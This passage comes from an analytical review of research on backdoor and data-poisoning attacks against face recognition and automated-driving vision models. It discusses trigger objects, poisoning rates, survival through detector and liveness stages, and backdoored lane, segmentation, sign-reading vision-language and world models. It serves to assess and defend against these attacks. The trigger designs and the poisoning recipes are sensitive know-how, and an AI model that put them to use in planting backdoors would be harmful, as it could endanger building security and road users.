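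| Filled-in tattoo | 99 | 95 | 99 | 90 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 68 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 98 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 | 63 | not tested |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the data. The training sets were small, so this is only about 75 to 145 photos. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every object except the earrings and, on one network, white tape.

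The success rates slightly overstate how well the attack works. Networks with no backdoor scored 10%, presumably because photos of the target person count as successes and each of the ten volunteers took a turn as the target. Sunglasses left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but on two of the networks the stickers and tattoos lowered it from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 93%. A company would probably investigate if its cameras misidentified one employee in ten.

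The last column describes a weaker attacker, such as a crowd worker, who supplies photos of only ten of the 75 people in the training set. The attacker poisoned a quarter of those photos, and the target was one of the other 65 people. Most of the objects still worked well, so an attacker doesn't need pictures of the person they want to impersonate.

An attacker who can alter training images may be able to plant a backdoor that a real object triggers in front of a camera, even without access to the people in the images. Wenger and colleagues digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto ordinary photos and trained on the results. The real objects later activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones did.

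### Why the earrings made a poor trigger

With earrings as the trigger, the attack on VGG16 succeeded only 80% of the time even when 40% of the training photos were poisoned, and accuracy on clean photos fell to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked much better, so size doesn't explain the earrings' weaker results.

Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a photo most affected the network's answer. Even in the network with the earring backdoor, these were the features of the face. They then edited the photos to move the earrings around, and the success rate fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. Other objects behaved similarly:

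| Object | Success on the face | Success off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

This is probably because these networks had already learned from a large set of faces that objects beside the face are of little use in identifying someone. The retraining changed only the last layers, which can't respond strongly to features the earlier layers mostly filter out. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data might learn to respond to earrings. But face recognition systems usually crop photos tightly, which would remove some objects at the edge of the head.

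### Recognising people the model has never seen

A closed-set model has one output for each person, so a company would have to change and retrain it whenever someone joined. Deployed systems are therefore commonly open-set. The supplier trains an embedding model on one group of people, and the customer uses it on an entirely different group. When a new employee enrols, the system stores the embedding *e* of their photo. When someone with photo *x* later comes to the door, the system calculates how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction:

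$$\cos\theta = \frac{f(x)\cdot e}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert} \ge \delta$$

Here *f* is the embedding model, θ is the angle between the two embeddings, and δ is a threshold the operator chooses. If the inequality holds, the system treats the two photos as showing the same person.

During training, a face recognition model has a temporary final layer that holds one direction for each person in the training set, and the loss pushes each face towards its own person's direction. The supplier discards this layer after training, which seems to defeat the attack. The person whose name the attacker put on the poisoned photos probably has no connection to the customer's company, so being mistaken for them would not give the attacker access.

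The attacker can still use the region of the embedding space where the poisoned model places faces with the trigger. Suppose training moves every such face to within 20° of the target person's direction. Any two of those faces are then at most 40° apart, so their cosine is at least 0.766, which is high enough to match under many thresholds. If an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, anyone else who wears it will match the accomplice.

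In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that closed-set attacks performed poorly in open-set recognition. One possible reason is that a closed-set attack succeeds as long as the target's score is the highest. A triggered face could be 60° from the target's direction and still be classified as the target if everyone else's directions were further away. But two such faces could be up to 120° apart, too far for an open-set system to match them. Voth and colleagues made the backdoor work by adding a new loss function, which requires control over the training as well as the data. If such control were always necessary, an outsider who could only supply photos would pose little threat to open-set systems.

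Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in face recognition networks using only poisoned data and the ordinary losses, which already require each face to be closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's by a set margin. When 5% of the training images had the trigger and the same false name, all five of their networks matched 100% of pairs of different people wearing the trigger. The attack can also work at 0.05%, but not at 0.01%.

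The attack worked much less well when the planted photos were labeled with the correct names. With a small patch as the trigger, the success rate was never above 14%. With a pattern covering the whole face, it ranged from 6% to 84%, depending on the network and the test photos. A larger mask-like patch reached 100%, but the researchers tried it on only one network.

Another of their tests is more worrying for datasets assembled from web links. They put the trigger on photos and shuffled the names, so that no single person was the target. The networks still matched between 95.5% and 100% of pairs wearing the trigger. A plausible explanation is that nothing in a face helps to predict a random name, so giving all those faces a similar embedding doesn't make the network's predictions worse. An owner of lapsed domains, who can change pictures but not names, could in principle do the same.

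This version worked less often, however, when Le Roux and colleagues put one of these models behind a face detector and a liveness check. The share of matches fell from 100% to 2.4% for the small patch and from 95.5% to 55.7% for the pattern covering the face.

### From the camera to the match

An embedding model is only one part of a working system. Le Roux and colleagues tested the whole sequence:

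1. A detector finds the face in the camera image and marks points such as the eyes. Software uses these points to rotate and scale the face into a standard position.
2. A liveness check estimates whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a printed photo or a screen.
3. The embedding model computes the face's embedding.
4. A matcher compares it with the embedding stored at enrolment.

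The first three steps each use a neural network, and the networks may come from different suppliers. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models into 20 systems. They tested the systems against 15 kinds of attack, tampering with one network at a time. The test images were 2,048 photos of live faces and 2,048 of fakes, from 256 people.

A backdoored detector can cause a false match without any change to the embedding model. In one attack, the trigger makes the detector misplace the eyes and other points on the face, so the software tilts the face. The embedding model was not trained on faces tilted like this and gives many of them similar embeddings. In another attack, the detector finds a face in a printed pattern, and the system enrols the pattern and later recognises it.

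The liveness check is also vulnerable. Tested on their own, the backdoored liveness models accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) reports that poisoned data could stop such a model from detecting chosen fakes.

An attack has to get through every step. Le Roux and colleagues call the share that does so the survival rate:

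$$S = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{accepted as live}) \times P(\text{matched})$$

Each probability applies only to the faces that passed the previous step. In one of the 20 systems, a detector attack that tilted the faces had a survival rate of

$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 = 93.4\%$$

A backdoor in the embedding model, with a small patch as its trigger, did much worse:

$$0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 = 19.8\%$$

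The backdoor worked almost perfectly on the embedding model, which matched 97.8% of the pairs that reached it, but the liveness check had already rejected four faces in five. The table shows these rates and those for other attacks on the same system, in percent.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (tilts the face) | Pattern over the face | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
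| Detector (finds a false face) | Patterned square | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Liveness check | Pattern over the face | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Embedding model | Pattern over the face | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Embedding model | Small patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoored network is enough to compromise a whole system, but this is true only of some combinations and depends heavily on the other networks. When they replaced the first liveness model with a second one, the detector attack's survival rate fell from 93.4% to 0.9%. Across all five embedding models, between 83% and 94% of these attacks succeeded with the first liveness model, and no more than 1% with the second.

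### A liveness check that rejected almost everyone

All of these survival rates are hard to apply to a real building because the liveness checks rejected most ordinary live faces. The same tables show that the check in the system above rejected 96% of them even without a backdoor, and the second liveness model rejected 85%.

Neither model was this bad on its own. At the setting where a model makes both kinds of error equally often, the first wrongly rejected 2.8% of live faces and the second 4.5%. The way the system prepared the images may explain part of the problem but not all of it, because backdoored versions of the first liveness model rejected only 8% to 21% of live faces in the same system.

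The high rejection rate probably makes the attack on the embedding model look weaker than it is. The attacker in that test is a living person with a patch on their face, whom a properly working liveness check ought to accept. If it accepted 90% of such people, the survival rate would be

$$0.990 \times 0.90 \times 0.978 = 87\%$$

The direction of the error is harder to determine for the detector attack. The liveness check rejected 96% of ordinary faces but accepted 97.6% of the tilted ones, which suggests that its results had little to do with liveness. A better-adjusted check might accept the tilted faces because they belong to living people, or reject them because they look strange.

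A further test adds to the doubt. Some systems check the quality of a face image before using it. When the researchers added such a check before the liveness check, the survival rate for the small patch rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An extra check can only remove faces, so something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps how the software prepared the images.

The system also seems to have used a lenient matching threshold. When a trigger had no real effect, the clean embedding model still matched about 3% of pairs of different people. Le Roux and colleagues separately measured their models at stricter thresholds, which match only one in 1,000 or 10,000 such pairs. A stricter threshold would probably do little against the backdoored embedding model, which puts triggered faces close together. It could do more against attacks that rely on errors by a clean embedding model.

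Some of the apparent success of the pattern over the face comes from that kind of confusion. In the tests of backdoored liveness checks, the embedding model had no backdoor, yet it matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when the same strong pattern covered both faces. The backdoored embedding model matched 95.3%. The two tests used different photos, but the backdoor seems to have added little. It made a much clearer difference with the small patch, where the embedding model matched 2.9% of pairs without the backdoor and 97.8% with it.

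### The need for an insider

Nearly all of these attacks require someone to enrol while wearing or holding the trigger, which is the biggest practical limit on backdoors in open-set systems. The survival rate doesn't reflect this limit because it covers only one pass through the detector and the liveness check. If the accomplice and the attacker each had a single attempt, the small-patch attack would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 19.8%, but the accomplice could keep trying until the enrolment worked.

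How hard it is to plant a backdoor through an enrolment photo depends on who supervises the enrolment. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that many systems let users add or update their own photos. They imagine a university student who enrols in disguise and sells the trigger, so that any number of buyers can enter the building. An official who takes the photo in person would probably ask the student to remove the disguise.

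An attacker with an accomplice, however, may not need a backdoor. Chen, Shen and colleagues designed a patch to hide the features that unpoisoned models use to tell people apart. An insider enrols while wearing the patch, and the system then matches other people wearing it to the insider. The researchers tested the attack on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, and its success rate reached 100% in some conditions. The patch is an adversarial example because it requires no poisoned training data, although the researchers call it a backdoor.

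Le Roux and colleagues tried the same idea in the system described above, with no backdoor in any network. The survival rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than the 19.8% for the backdoored embedding model with a small patch. They note that the adversarial pattern is larger and more conspicuous. A backdoor would let the attacker use a less noticeable pattern, but this is a modest advantage given the effort of poisoning a supplier's data.

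An attack that needed no accomplice would be much more dangerous. Le Roux and colleagues tried to train backdoors that would make a person wearing the trigger match many people who had enrolled normally. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and on four of the five networks it never exceeded 6.3%. They observed the highest rates in the models that had learned their ordinary task least well.

Geometry helps to explain why this is so difficult. Suppose that a good embedding model places different people at right angles to one another. For any single embedding, the squares of its cosines with *k* such people can't add up to more than 1. If it matches all of them, each cosine is at least δ, so

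$$k\,\delta^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

If different people's embeddings were all at right angles, a threshold of 0.5 would mean that one face could match at most four people, however many had enrolled. Real embeddings aren't perfectly at right angles, and a model that separates people poorly is more vulnerable to the attack.

Attempts to do this without a backdoor have been no more successful. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which faces designed to match many people did no better against clean models than an impostor who made no effort. Even so, a 15% chance of matching each enrolled person would be a serious problem at a door that admits anyone on a list of 100 employees, because the impostor needs to match only one of them.

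An attacker who can edit the model can also do without an insider. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes changing a network's parameters so that it no longer recognises a particular person, or treats two particular people as the same. Neither change requires anyone to wear a trigger. A dishonest supplier could make these changes, but an outsider who contributed a few photos could not.

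### In front of a real camera

Most of the results for whole systems come from triggers added to photos by computer, but Le Roux and colleagues also ran a small test with a real sticky note held in view of the camera. The backdoored embedding model had a success rate of 100% on edited images. They then photographed ten people over two days and compared photos of different people holding the note. The survival rate was about 70% when both photos came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days.

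The second figure better reflects how the attack would be used, because the accomplice would normally enrol days or months before anyone tried to get in. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering the note's edges with a hand or squeezing the note could also make the attack fail. Each day had only a little over 50 pairs of photos, so the percentages are rough.

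A 20% chance may still be enough if the system allows several attempts. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 = 67\%$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a person who fails in a certain light will probably fail again in the same light. But they could move or come back later, unless the system locked them out or alerted a guard.

The detector attack that tilts the face had the highest survival rate on edited images, but in front of a camera the detector flickered between the right and wrong positions, and the researchers did not calculate a rate for that test. The attack that makes the detector find a face in a printed pattern worked more than 95% of the time when both people showed the same pattern. A guard would notice a visitor holding up a sheet of paper, so this attack mainly threatens unattended doors.

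Ordinary camera defects are less of an obstacle to the attack. Wenger and colleagues blurred their test photos, compressed them and added noise. Sunglasses and bandanas still activated the backdoor, even when the images were poor enough to reduce clean accuracy. With some smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with accuracy. This fits the sticky-note result, in which changes in the scene seem to have mattered more than image quality.

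### Face models trained without labels

Some newer face models learn from unlabelled photos, for example by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. Customers then train small classifiers on top of these models. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in such a model by retraining it, much as BadEncoder did with general image encoders. The trigger was a subtle change to the face, such as different eyebrows or make-up, which a person checking the image could easily take for normal variation.

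The researchers report a high attack success rate and little loss of performance on ordinary images. Some defences look for images whose embeddings stay suspiciously stable under noise, so the researchers also trained the model to make its embeddings of triggered faces unstable under noise.

But the researchers tested classifiers of race, emotion and age, which don't identify people. An error about emotion wouldn't let an intruder into a building, though an error about age might get a child past an age check. The attacker also has to supply the model, so the study doesn't show what a contributor of poisoned photos could do. The researchers imitated a real camera with computer-generated blur, compression and noise, but left out the changes in lighting that may have made the sticky note less effective.

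### Where the systems are used and who supplies them

Face recognition is already widespread. In *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) lists phones, laptops and automated airport border gates among its uses. Chen and colleagues described its use for boarding-pass checks, mobile banking and staff entrances as early as 2017. Chen, Shen and colleagues cite figures showing that 64 countries adopted it for surveillance between 2017 and 2019, and that about 60% of governments used it in some airports. Those figures are several years old and don't measure how many of the systems a backdoor could affect.

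The need for an inside accomplice makes some of these uses less attractive than they appear. The usual open-set backdoor lets strangers pass as the accomplice. On a phone or in a banking app, the accomplice would be the owner of the phone or account, who could let strangers in more easily by sharing a password. At a border gate that compares travellers with their passport photos, the accomplice would first need to get a passport photo showing the trigger past the issuing office.

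Shared buildings are a more plausible target, because misusing one person's permission to enter puts everyone inside at risk. An accomplice with a staff or student account could let in unauthorized people without being present. But the system would record each entry under the accomplice's name, so the attack suits someone who expects to leave before anyone checks the records.

Researchers agree less on whether an outsider could poison a supplier's training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many cases because suppliers restrict access to their data. Le Roux and colleagues, several of whom work for the technology company Thales, write that face recognition systems commonly rely on outsourced data and training for several specialised models. Both could be right, since a supplier can restrict access to its finished dataset and still have filled it with photos from the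 web or from contractors.

These descriptions of the industry are general and don't count how many suppliers buy, scrape or commission their photos. The experiments used public collections, including MS1MV2 and VGGFace. Le Roux and colleagues say they couldn't test more advanced liveness checks because companies keep their best datasets and methods private. An airport or landlord buying a system may face the same difficulty, and has to ask the supplier where the training photos for each of the system's networks came from.

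## How exposed automated driving is

A face recognition system can decide from a single photo, but a driving system has to interpret a continuous stream of pictures and act on them while the vehicle is moving. Some vehicles already do this without a human driver. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Waymo's robotaxis in the United States, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis and Aurora's freight trucks in Texas.

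Researchers have planted backdoors in models for most of the visual tasks involved in driving. Most of their tests measured only the model's output, not how a vehicle acted on it.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

A driving system uses several kinds of vision model. A lane detector traces the lane boundaries. An object detector draws boxes around vehicles, people and signs, and labels each one. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as "road", "car" or "person", which shows where the road is clear. Some newer systems also predict what the camera will see next, or use a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words.

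None of these models steers the car directly. Sun and colleagues explain that many systems plan a series of waypoints, or positions for the car to reach, and a separate controller converts these into steering and acceleration. The system replans whenever it processes new pictures, so a car can often recover from a brief error.

A rough calculation shows how long an error has to last. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the controller limits sideways acceleration *a* to 2 m/s², the car's sideways movement after *t* seconds is at most

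$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

With a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, one wrong frame lasts 0.05 seconds and moves the car 2.5 millimetres sideways. The car takes 0.92 seconds to reach the lane boundary, or about 18 wrong frames in a row. At 50 km/h, it travels about 13 metres forward in that time.

Tracking objects over time also filters out occasional errors. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames. If each frame is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system accepts the wrong answer with probability

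$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

*P* is 6% when 20% of frames are wrong and 99% when 90% are wrong. Tracking therefore suppresses an unreliable backdoor but gives little protection against one that works in nearly every frame. Real frames also aren't independent, because a trigger that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

Other sources of information can conflict with the camera's output. A stored map may show a stop sign that the camera has missed. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can detect a car that a segmentation model has labelled as road, but they are less useful for reading a sign or finding a painted line. The outcome also depends on what the planner does when its sources conflict, since braking for an obstacle that isn't there can itself cause a collision.

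### Lanes

Lane detection has the most evidence from moving vehicles. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoor attacks on four lane detectors of different designs, trained on TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in a particular arrangement. The researchers added the cones to 20 to 100 images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew a lane boundary so that it pointed the wrong way.

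A lane detector draws lines instead of choosing a class, so it has no obvious way to be scored by counting wrong answers. Han and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lines. The table gives the average angle in degrees for 50 ordinary images and for the same 50 with cones added.

| Detector | Backdoored, no cones | Honest, cones | Backdoored with 20 images, cones | Backdoored with 100 images, cones |
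|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8 | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| LaneATT | 0.6 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Twenty poisoned images worked almost as well as 100, and the detectors remained accurate when there were no cones.

The angles look more alarming than they are, because the researchers seem to have measured them in the camera picture, where perspective exaggerates a change of direction. On a flat, straight road with a level camera, the two angles are related by

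$$\tan\alpha_{\text{picture}} = \frac{d}{h}\,\tan\alpha_{\text{road}}$$

Here *h* is the height of the camera and *d* is the distance to the nearest road it can see. If the camera is 1.5 metres up and sees the road from 4 metres ahead, an angle of 23° in the picture is about 9° on the road. A car that followed such a line exactly would still leave its lane within about 5 metres.

The researchers also tried a version that used the same kind of image-shrinking camouflage as OmClic, so that a reviewer would see correct lane markings and no cones. The resulting angles were between 21° and 35°. The attacker has to know how the victim shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 published lane detectors that Han and colleagues checked used one of two common methods.

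Han and colleagues then put real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, in front of a development car running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. This shows that a lane backdoor can cause a real vehicle to crash. But the paper's main text gives only examples from these tests, without the number of failed attempts, so it gives little idea of how often the attack would work.

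The cones look different as a car approaches, and the light may differ from that in the training pictures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested how much this matters. They poisoned 10% of TuSimple, about 360 images, to make the detectors place every lane line 60 pixels to one side. They compared the cones with a new trigger of scattered brown pixels that resembled mud. The table shows the attack success rate against LaneATT, which is the percentage of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them.

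| Change to the trigger or scene | Cones | Mud-like pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 94 |
| Different position | 55 | 87 |
| Different viewpoint | 64 | 94 |
| Different size | 93 | 93 |
| Sunlight | 51 | 92 |
| Shadow | 52 | 94 |
| Rain | 79 | 94 |
| Snow | 60 | 92 |

A detector can apparently score about 50% here while ignoring the trigger, so that score doesn't mean the attack worked half the time. With another of the detectors, a white square scored about 53% whether or not anything changed. By that standard, the cone backdoor had almost stopped working when the cones moved or the light changed. The mud-like trigger was much more robust, although all of these changes were simulated on stored images.

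Zhang, Liu and colleagues also installed a backdoored LaneATT model on a small robot, which drove along an indoor track at 1 km/h. They ran 20 trials for each combination of trigger and camera conditions. The robot left its lane in 90% to 95% of trials with mud-like stickers on the track and in 75% to 85% with a slightly dirty lens, compared with 5% to 10% with neither. These are driving errors as well as wrong predictions, but the robot was moving very slowly. At 20 pictures a second, a camera takes 72 pictures per metre at 1 km/h and fewer than two at 50 km/h, so a car at normal speed would capture the trigger in far fewer pictures.

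The mud-like trigger has a different drawback for the attacker, because ordinary mud might also activate the backdoor. Ten mud patterns that weren't in the training data did so. A company that tested its cars on dirty roads could find the fault without knowing it was planted. The attacker therefore has to compromise between a rare trigger that may fail in new conditions and a common one that may reveal the backdoor.

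Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, had a similar problem in a driving simulator. Their trigger was the movement of other vehicles, and their agents received lidar-based data instead of camera images. An agent trained to swerve when two cars overtook it together also swerved when only one did. The researchers had to add counterexamples to the training data to make the backdoor more selective.

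*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) made the poisoned images look more natural by using an image generator to add mud or a traffic cone to the part of the road that most affected the lane detector's output. The attacker had access to the training set, knew which detector the victim would use and poisoned 10% of the images, about 8,800 in the larger of the two datasets. Some of the researchers work for the Chinese carmaker Changan.

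On stored images from that dataset, the attack moved the lanes in LaneATT with a success rate of 74%, compared with 47% for the white square. The researchers also took 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, and the rate on these was 57%. It fell to between 45% and 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs. These lower rates are about the same as the white square's 47% on stored images, so the backdoor may have had little effect left, although Liao and colleagues call the drops slight and conclude that the attack is robust.

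### Free road and obstacles

A backdoor in a segmentation model can make it miss an obstacle or detect one that isn't there. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four label changes on stored driving pictures. The trigger made a model label cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, or pavement as road. Across three models, 90% to 98% of the affected pixels got the attacker's label, and the models stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary pictures.

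These results match the paper's figures for a 20% poisoning rate, which is unrealistic for most outsiders. At 5%, the success rate was still between 88% and 93% on the one model tested. The dataset has 10,000 pictures with labels for every pixel, so 5% is at most 500 pictures. The attacker must alter both the picture and the labels of the relevant pixels.

Some types of object were easier to make disappear than others. The table shows the share of pixels that the model labelled as road when the trigger was present.

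| Object | Pixels labelled as road |
|---|---|
| Car | 94% |
| Bicycle | 80% |
| Bus | 79% |
| Person | 75% |
| Truck | 73% |
| Rider | 41% |
| Motorcycle | 41% |
| Train | 1% |

Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. The figures are for pixels, not whole objects. If a model still labels a quarter of a pedestrian's pixels as "person", the planner may have enough information to stop. Even a car that disappears completely from the camera's output may still show up on radar or lidar.

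The trigger also had to be on the car to hide it reliably. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the picture cut the success rate from 94% to 70%. This would make it hard to hide all the traffic with one roadside object, but it also lets an attacker target particular cars. In one test, the attack made the model mislabel only the one marked car, and succeeded 91% of the time. In another, the trigger worked only on red cars.

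The researchers suggest that someone could print the trigger and stick it to a parked car, but they didn't try this. They used a computer to add the trigger to their pictures as a partly transparent shape. A printed copy would look different, and its appearance would change with distance and light. So there is much less evidence that segmentation backdoors would work on the road than there is for lane-detection backdoors.

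### Road signs

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that carmakers including Tesla, Nissan and Honda already use sign recognition. It tested backdoors in two object detectors and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The trigger was a mark in fluorescent ink that is invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it, so the attacker could choose when to activate the backdoor.

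The trigger could make a model miss a sign, detect a stop sign on a blank board or mistake another sign for a stop sign. Yuan and colleagues took 104 photographs of real signs on a closed road, whereas Gu and colleagues had photographed a single stop sign with a sticker. The attack success rate at 5 metres was between 94% and 100% for all four models and all three kinds of error.

The success rate fell sharply beyond 20 metres, because the sign was too small in the picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, since cars act on a sign only once they are near enough to recognise it. That depends on whether the car has already read the sign correctly from further away and remembers it. If it has, hiding the sign for the last 20 metres, which take 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, may have no effect. Making the car detect a stop sign that isn't there could be more dangerous, because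 the car might brake suddenly.

Brightness also affected the attack. At an indoor-like 1,000 lux, it worked on at least 96% of photographs for the three models in this test, but at 3,000 lux the rate fell to between 84% and 90%. Daylight is often much brighter than 3,000 lux, yet the researchers also report success rates of 91% to 96% in sunny weather. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how well the trigger would work in full sun.

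The vision-language models had to identify the sign and recommend what the vehicle should do. With the trigger present, a backdoored model could generate a fluent explanation of why the car should stop, or output that there was no sign and that it was safe to continue. Such errors would be worrying if a driving system followed the advice. But the researchers photographed the signs with a phone and sent the pictures to the models, so no vehicle acted on the answers, and they acknowledge that they tested components rather than a whole vehicle.

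The attacker in the study also fully controlled the training and then offered the finished model to other people. The study is therefore better evidence of the danger of downloading a model than of what a dishonest labeller could do.

### Predicting what happens next

A video world model predicts how a scene will develop so the planner can respond to where other road users are going. It learns from ordinary video, using later frames as the correct answers for predictions from earlier ones. An attacker can therefore teach it to make false predictions without changing any labels.

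Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, planted a backdoor in a world model, using an oncoming delivery rider in yellow as the trigger. They took short clips from a public driving dataset and added the rider to the first four frames but not the next four. The world model learned to predict that such a rider would soon disappear. A separate planning model, trained only on correct driving, then chose a path using the world model's internal representation of the future.

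The researchers prepared 2,613 altered clips and drew 5% of each pass through the training data from them. The table gives results for stored video in which the rider appeared in all four frames the model saw. An unsafe path is one that continues forward when the car should give way.

| World model | Rider missing from predicted future | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean clips | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
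| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% of clips poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The last row shows how an error spreads through the system. When the rider was missing from the predicted future, the planned path was unsafe in

$$\frac{0.862}{0.925} = 93\%$$

of cases. The planning model had learned from correct examples but relied on a false prediction.

The rate for both errors together fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when the tests included clips in which the rider appeared in only some frames. Tracking over time is also least likely to filter out a trigger that stays in view.

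The backdoor didn't seem very selective. The backdoored model made both errors for 25% of riders in blue and 31% of yellow bicycles. The paper doesn't report how often a clean model made the same errors with these objects, but the rates are well above the clean model's 12.5% for the yellow rider. If the backdoor is responsible, it endangers cyclists unconnected to the attack, and a company that tested its system around enough of them might notice the errors.

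Shuai and colleagues tested the models on stored video, without driving a real or simulated car. They checked the planned path only once, so the system had no chance to correct itself as the rider came closer. The models also had no radar or lidar data to check the prediction against. The study covers one driving system and one trigger, and the researchers don't claim that the result applies to other systems or triggers.

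### Whose training data an outsider could reach

Companies that operate their own test vehicles can record much of their training data themselves, so attackers can't tamper with those recordings through expired web domains. These companies still need people to label the pictures, and they may build on models from elsewhere. The table shows what the attacker changed in each camera study and the most realistic test of the result.

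| Study | What the attacker changed | Amount | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Pictures and lane labels | 20–100 of 3,626 images | Road vehicle and small unmanned vehicle |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Pictures and lane labels | About 360 of 3,626 images | Small indoor robot |
| Liao and colleagues | Pictures and lane labels | 10%, or up to about 8,800 images | Photographs on closed roads |
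| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | Pictures and pixel labels | 20%, with some tests at 5% | Stored images |
| Yuan and colleagues | The whole training process | Full control | Photographs of real signs |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video | 5%, from 2,613 altered clips | Stored video |

Outside labelling is common. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that the makers of the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI with labelling, and that the makers of BDD100K used Mechanical Turk. They also cite surveys and industry studies that describe a market of labelling firms that driving companies routinely rely on. This is good evidence that contractors handle driving data, but it doesn't show which companies use them for which models, or how closely those companies check the work.

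Han and colleagues use this reliance on contractors to justify their attack, in which a dishonest data vendor or labelling firm poisons the dataset. But their attacker changes the pictures as well as the labels, as do most of the others in the table. If a company keeps its original recordings and takes back only the labels, a contractor can't carry out these attacks as the researchers tested them. The contractor would have to find a suitable trigger already in the recordings, such as a common object, and mislabel enough of the scenes containing it. None of these studies tested this kind of attack for driving.

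A firm that buys recordings, or trains on public driving datasets, is more exposed because the supplier can alter both the images and their labels. Such an attack is more plausible because Han and colleagues' study used only 20 poisoned images, which would be easy to include in a delivery. But the study used TuSimple, a small dataset. None of the driving studies kept the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones, so they don't show whether 20 would still be enough among millions.

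Backdoors can also enter through pretrained models. Shuai and colleagues write that developers often adapt driving world models from published models, outside recordings or other people's training pipelines. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about sign recognition. Retraining on clean recordings may not remove a backdoor like the one Jin and colleagues designed, which depends on the attacker guessing well what the customer's data looks like. Road scenes are easier to guess than most data because public driving datasets contain many of them.

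These routes probably matter most to smaller developers and suppliers, which have less data of their own, but large operators may use similar technology. Han and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo uses the same general approach to lane detection as one of the networks they attacked, and the open-source driving system OpenPilot uses the approach of another. The shared designs make it harder to dismiss the results as peculiar to laboratory models, though they don't mean that anyone has poisoned the data.

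Poisoned data can also stay in use longer than a poisoned model. If a company replaces its model every few months but keeps adding to the same dataset, each new model may learn the backdoor again. An attacker who instead supplied a tampered model would lose the backdoor once the company stopped building on that model.

### What a backdoor adds to simpler attacks

Someone who wants to cause an accident can cover a stop sign, paint a false line or move some cones. None of these requires access to training data or knowledge of the car's software. They can mislead human drivers as well as automated cars, and anyone who passes can see that something is wrong.

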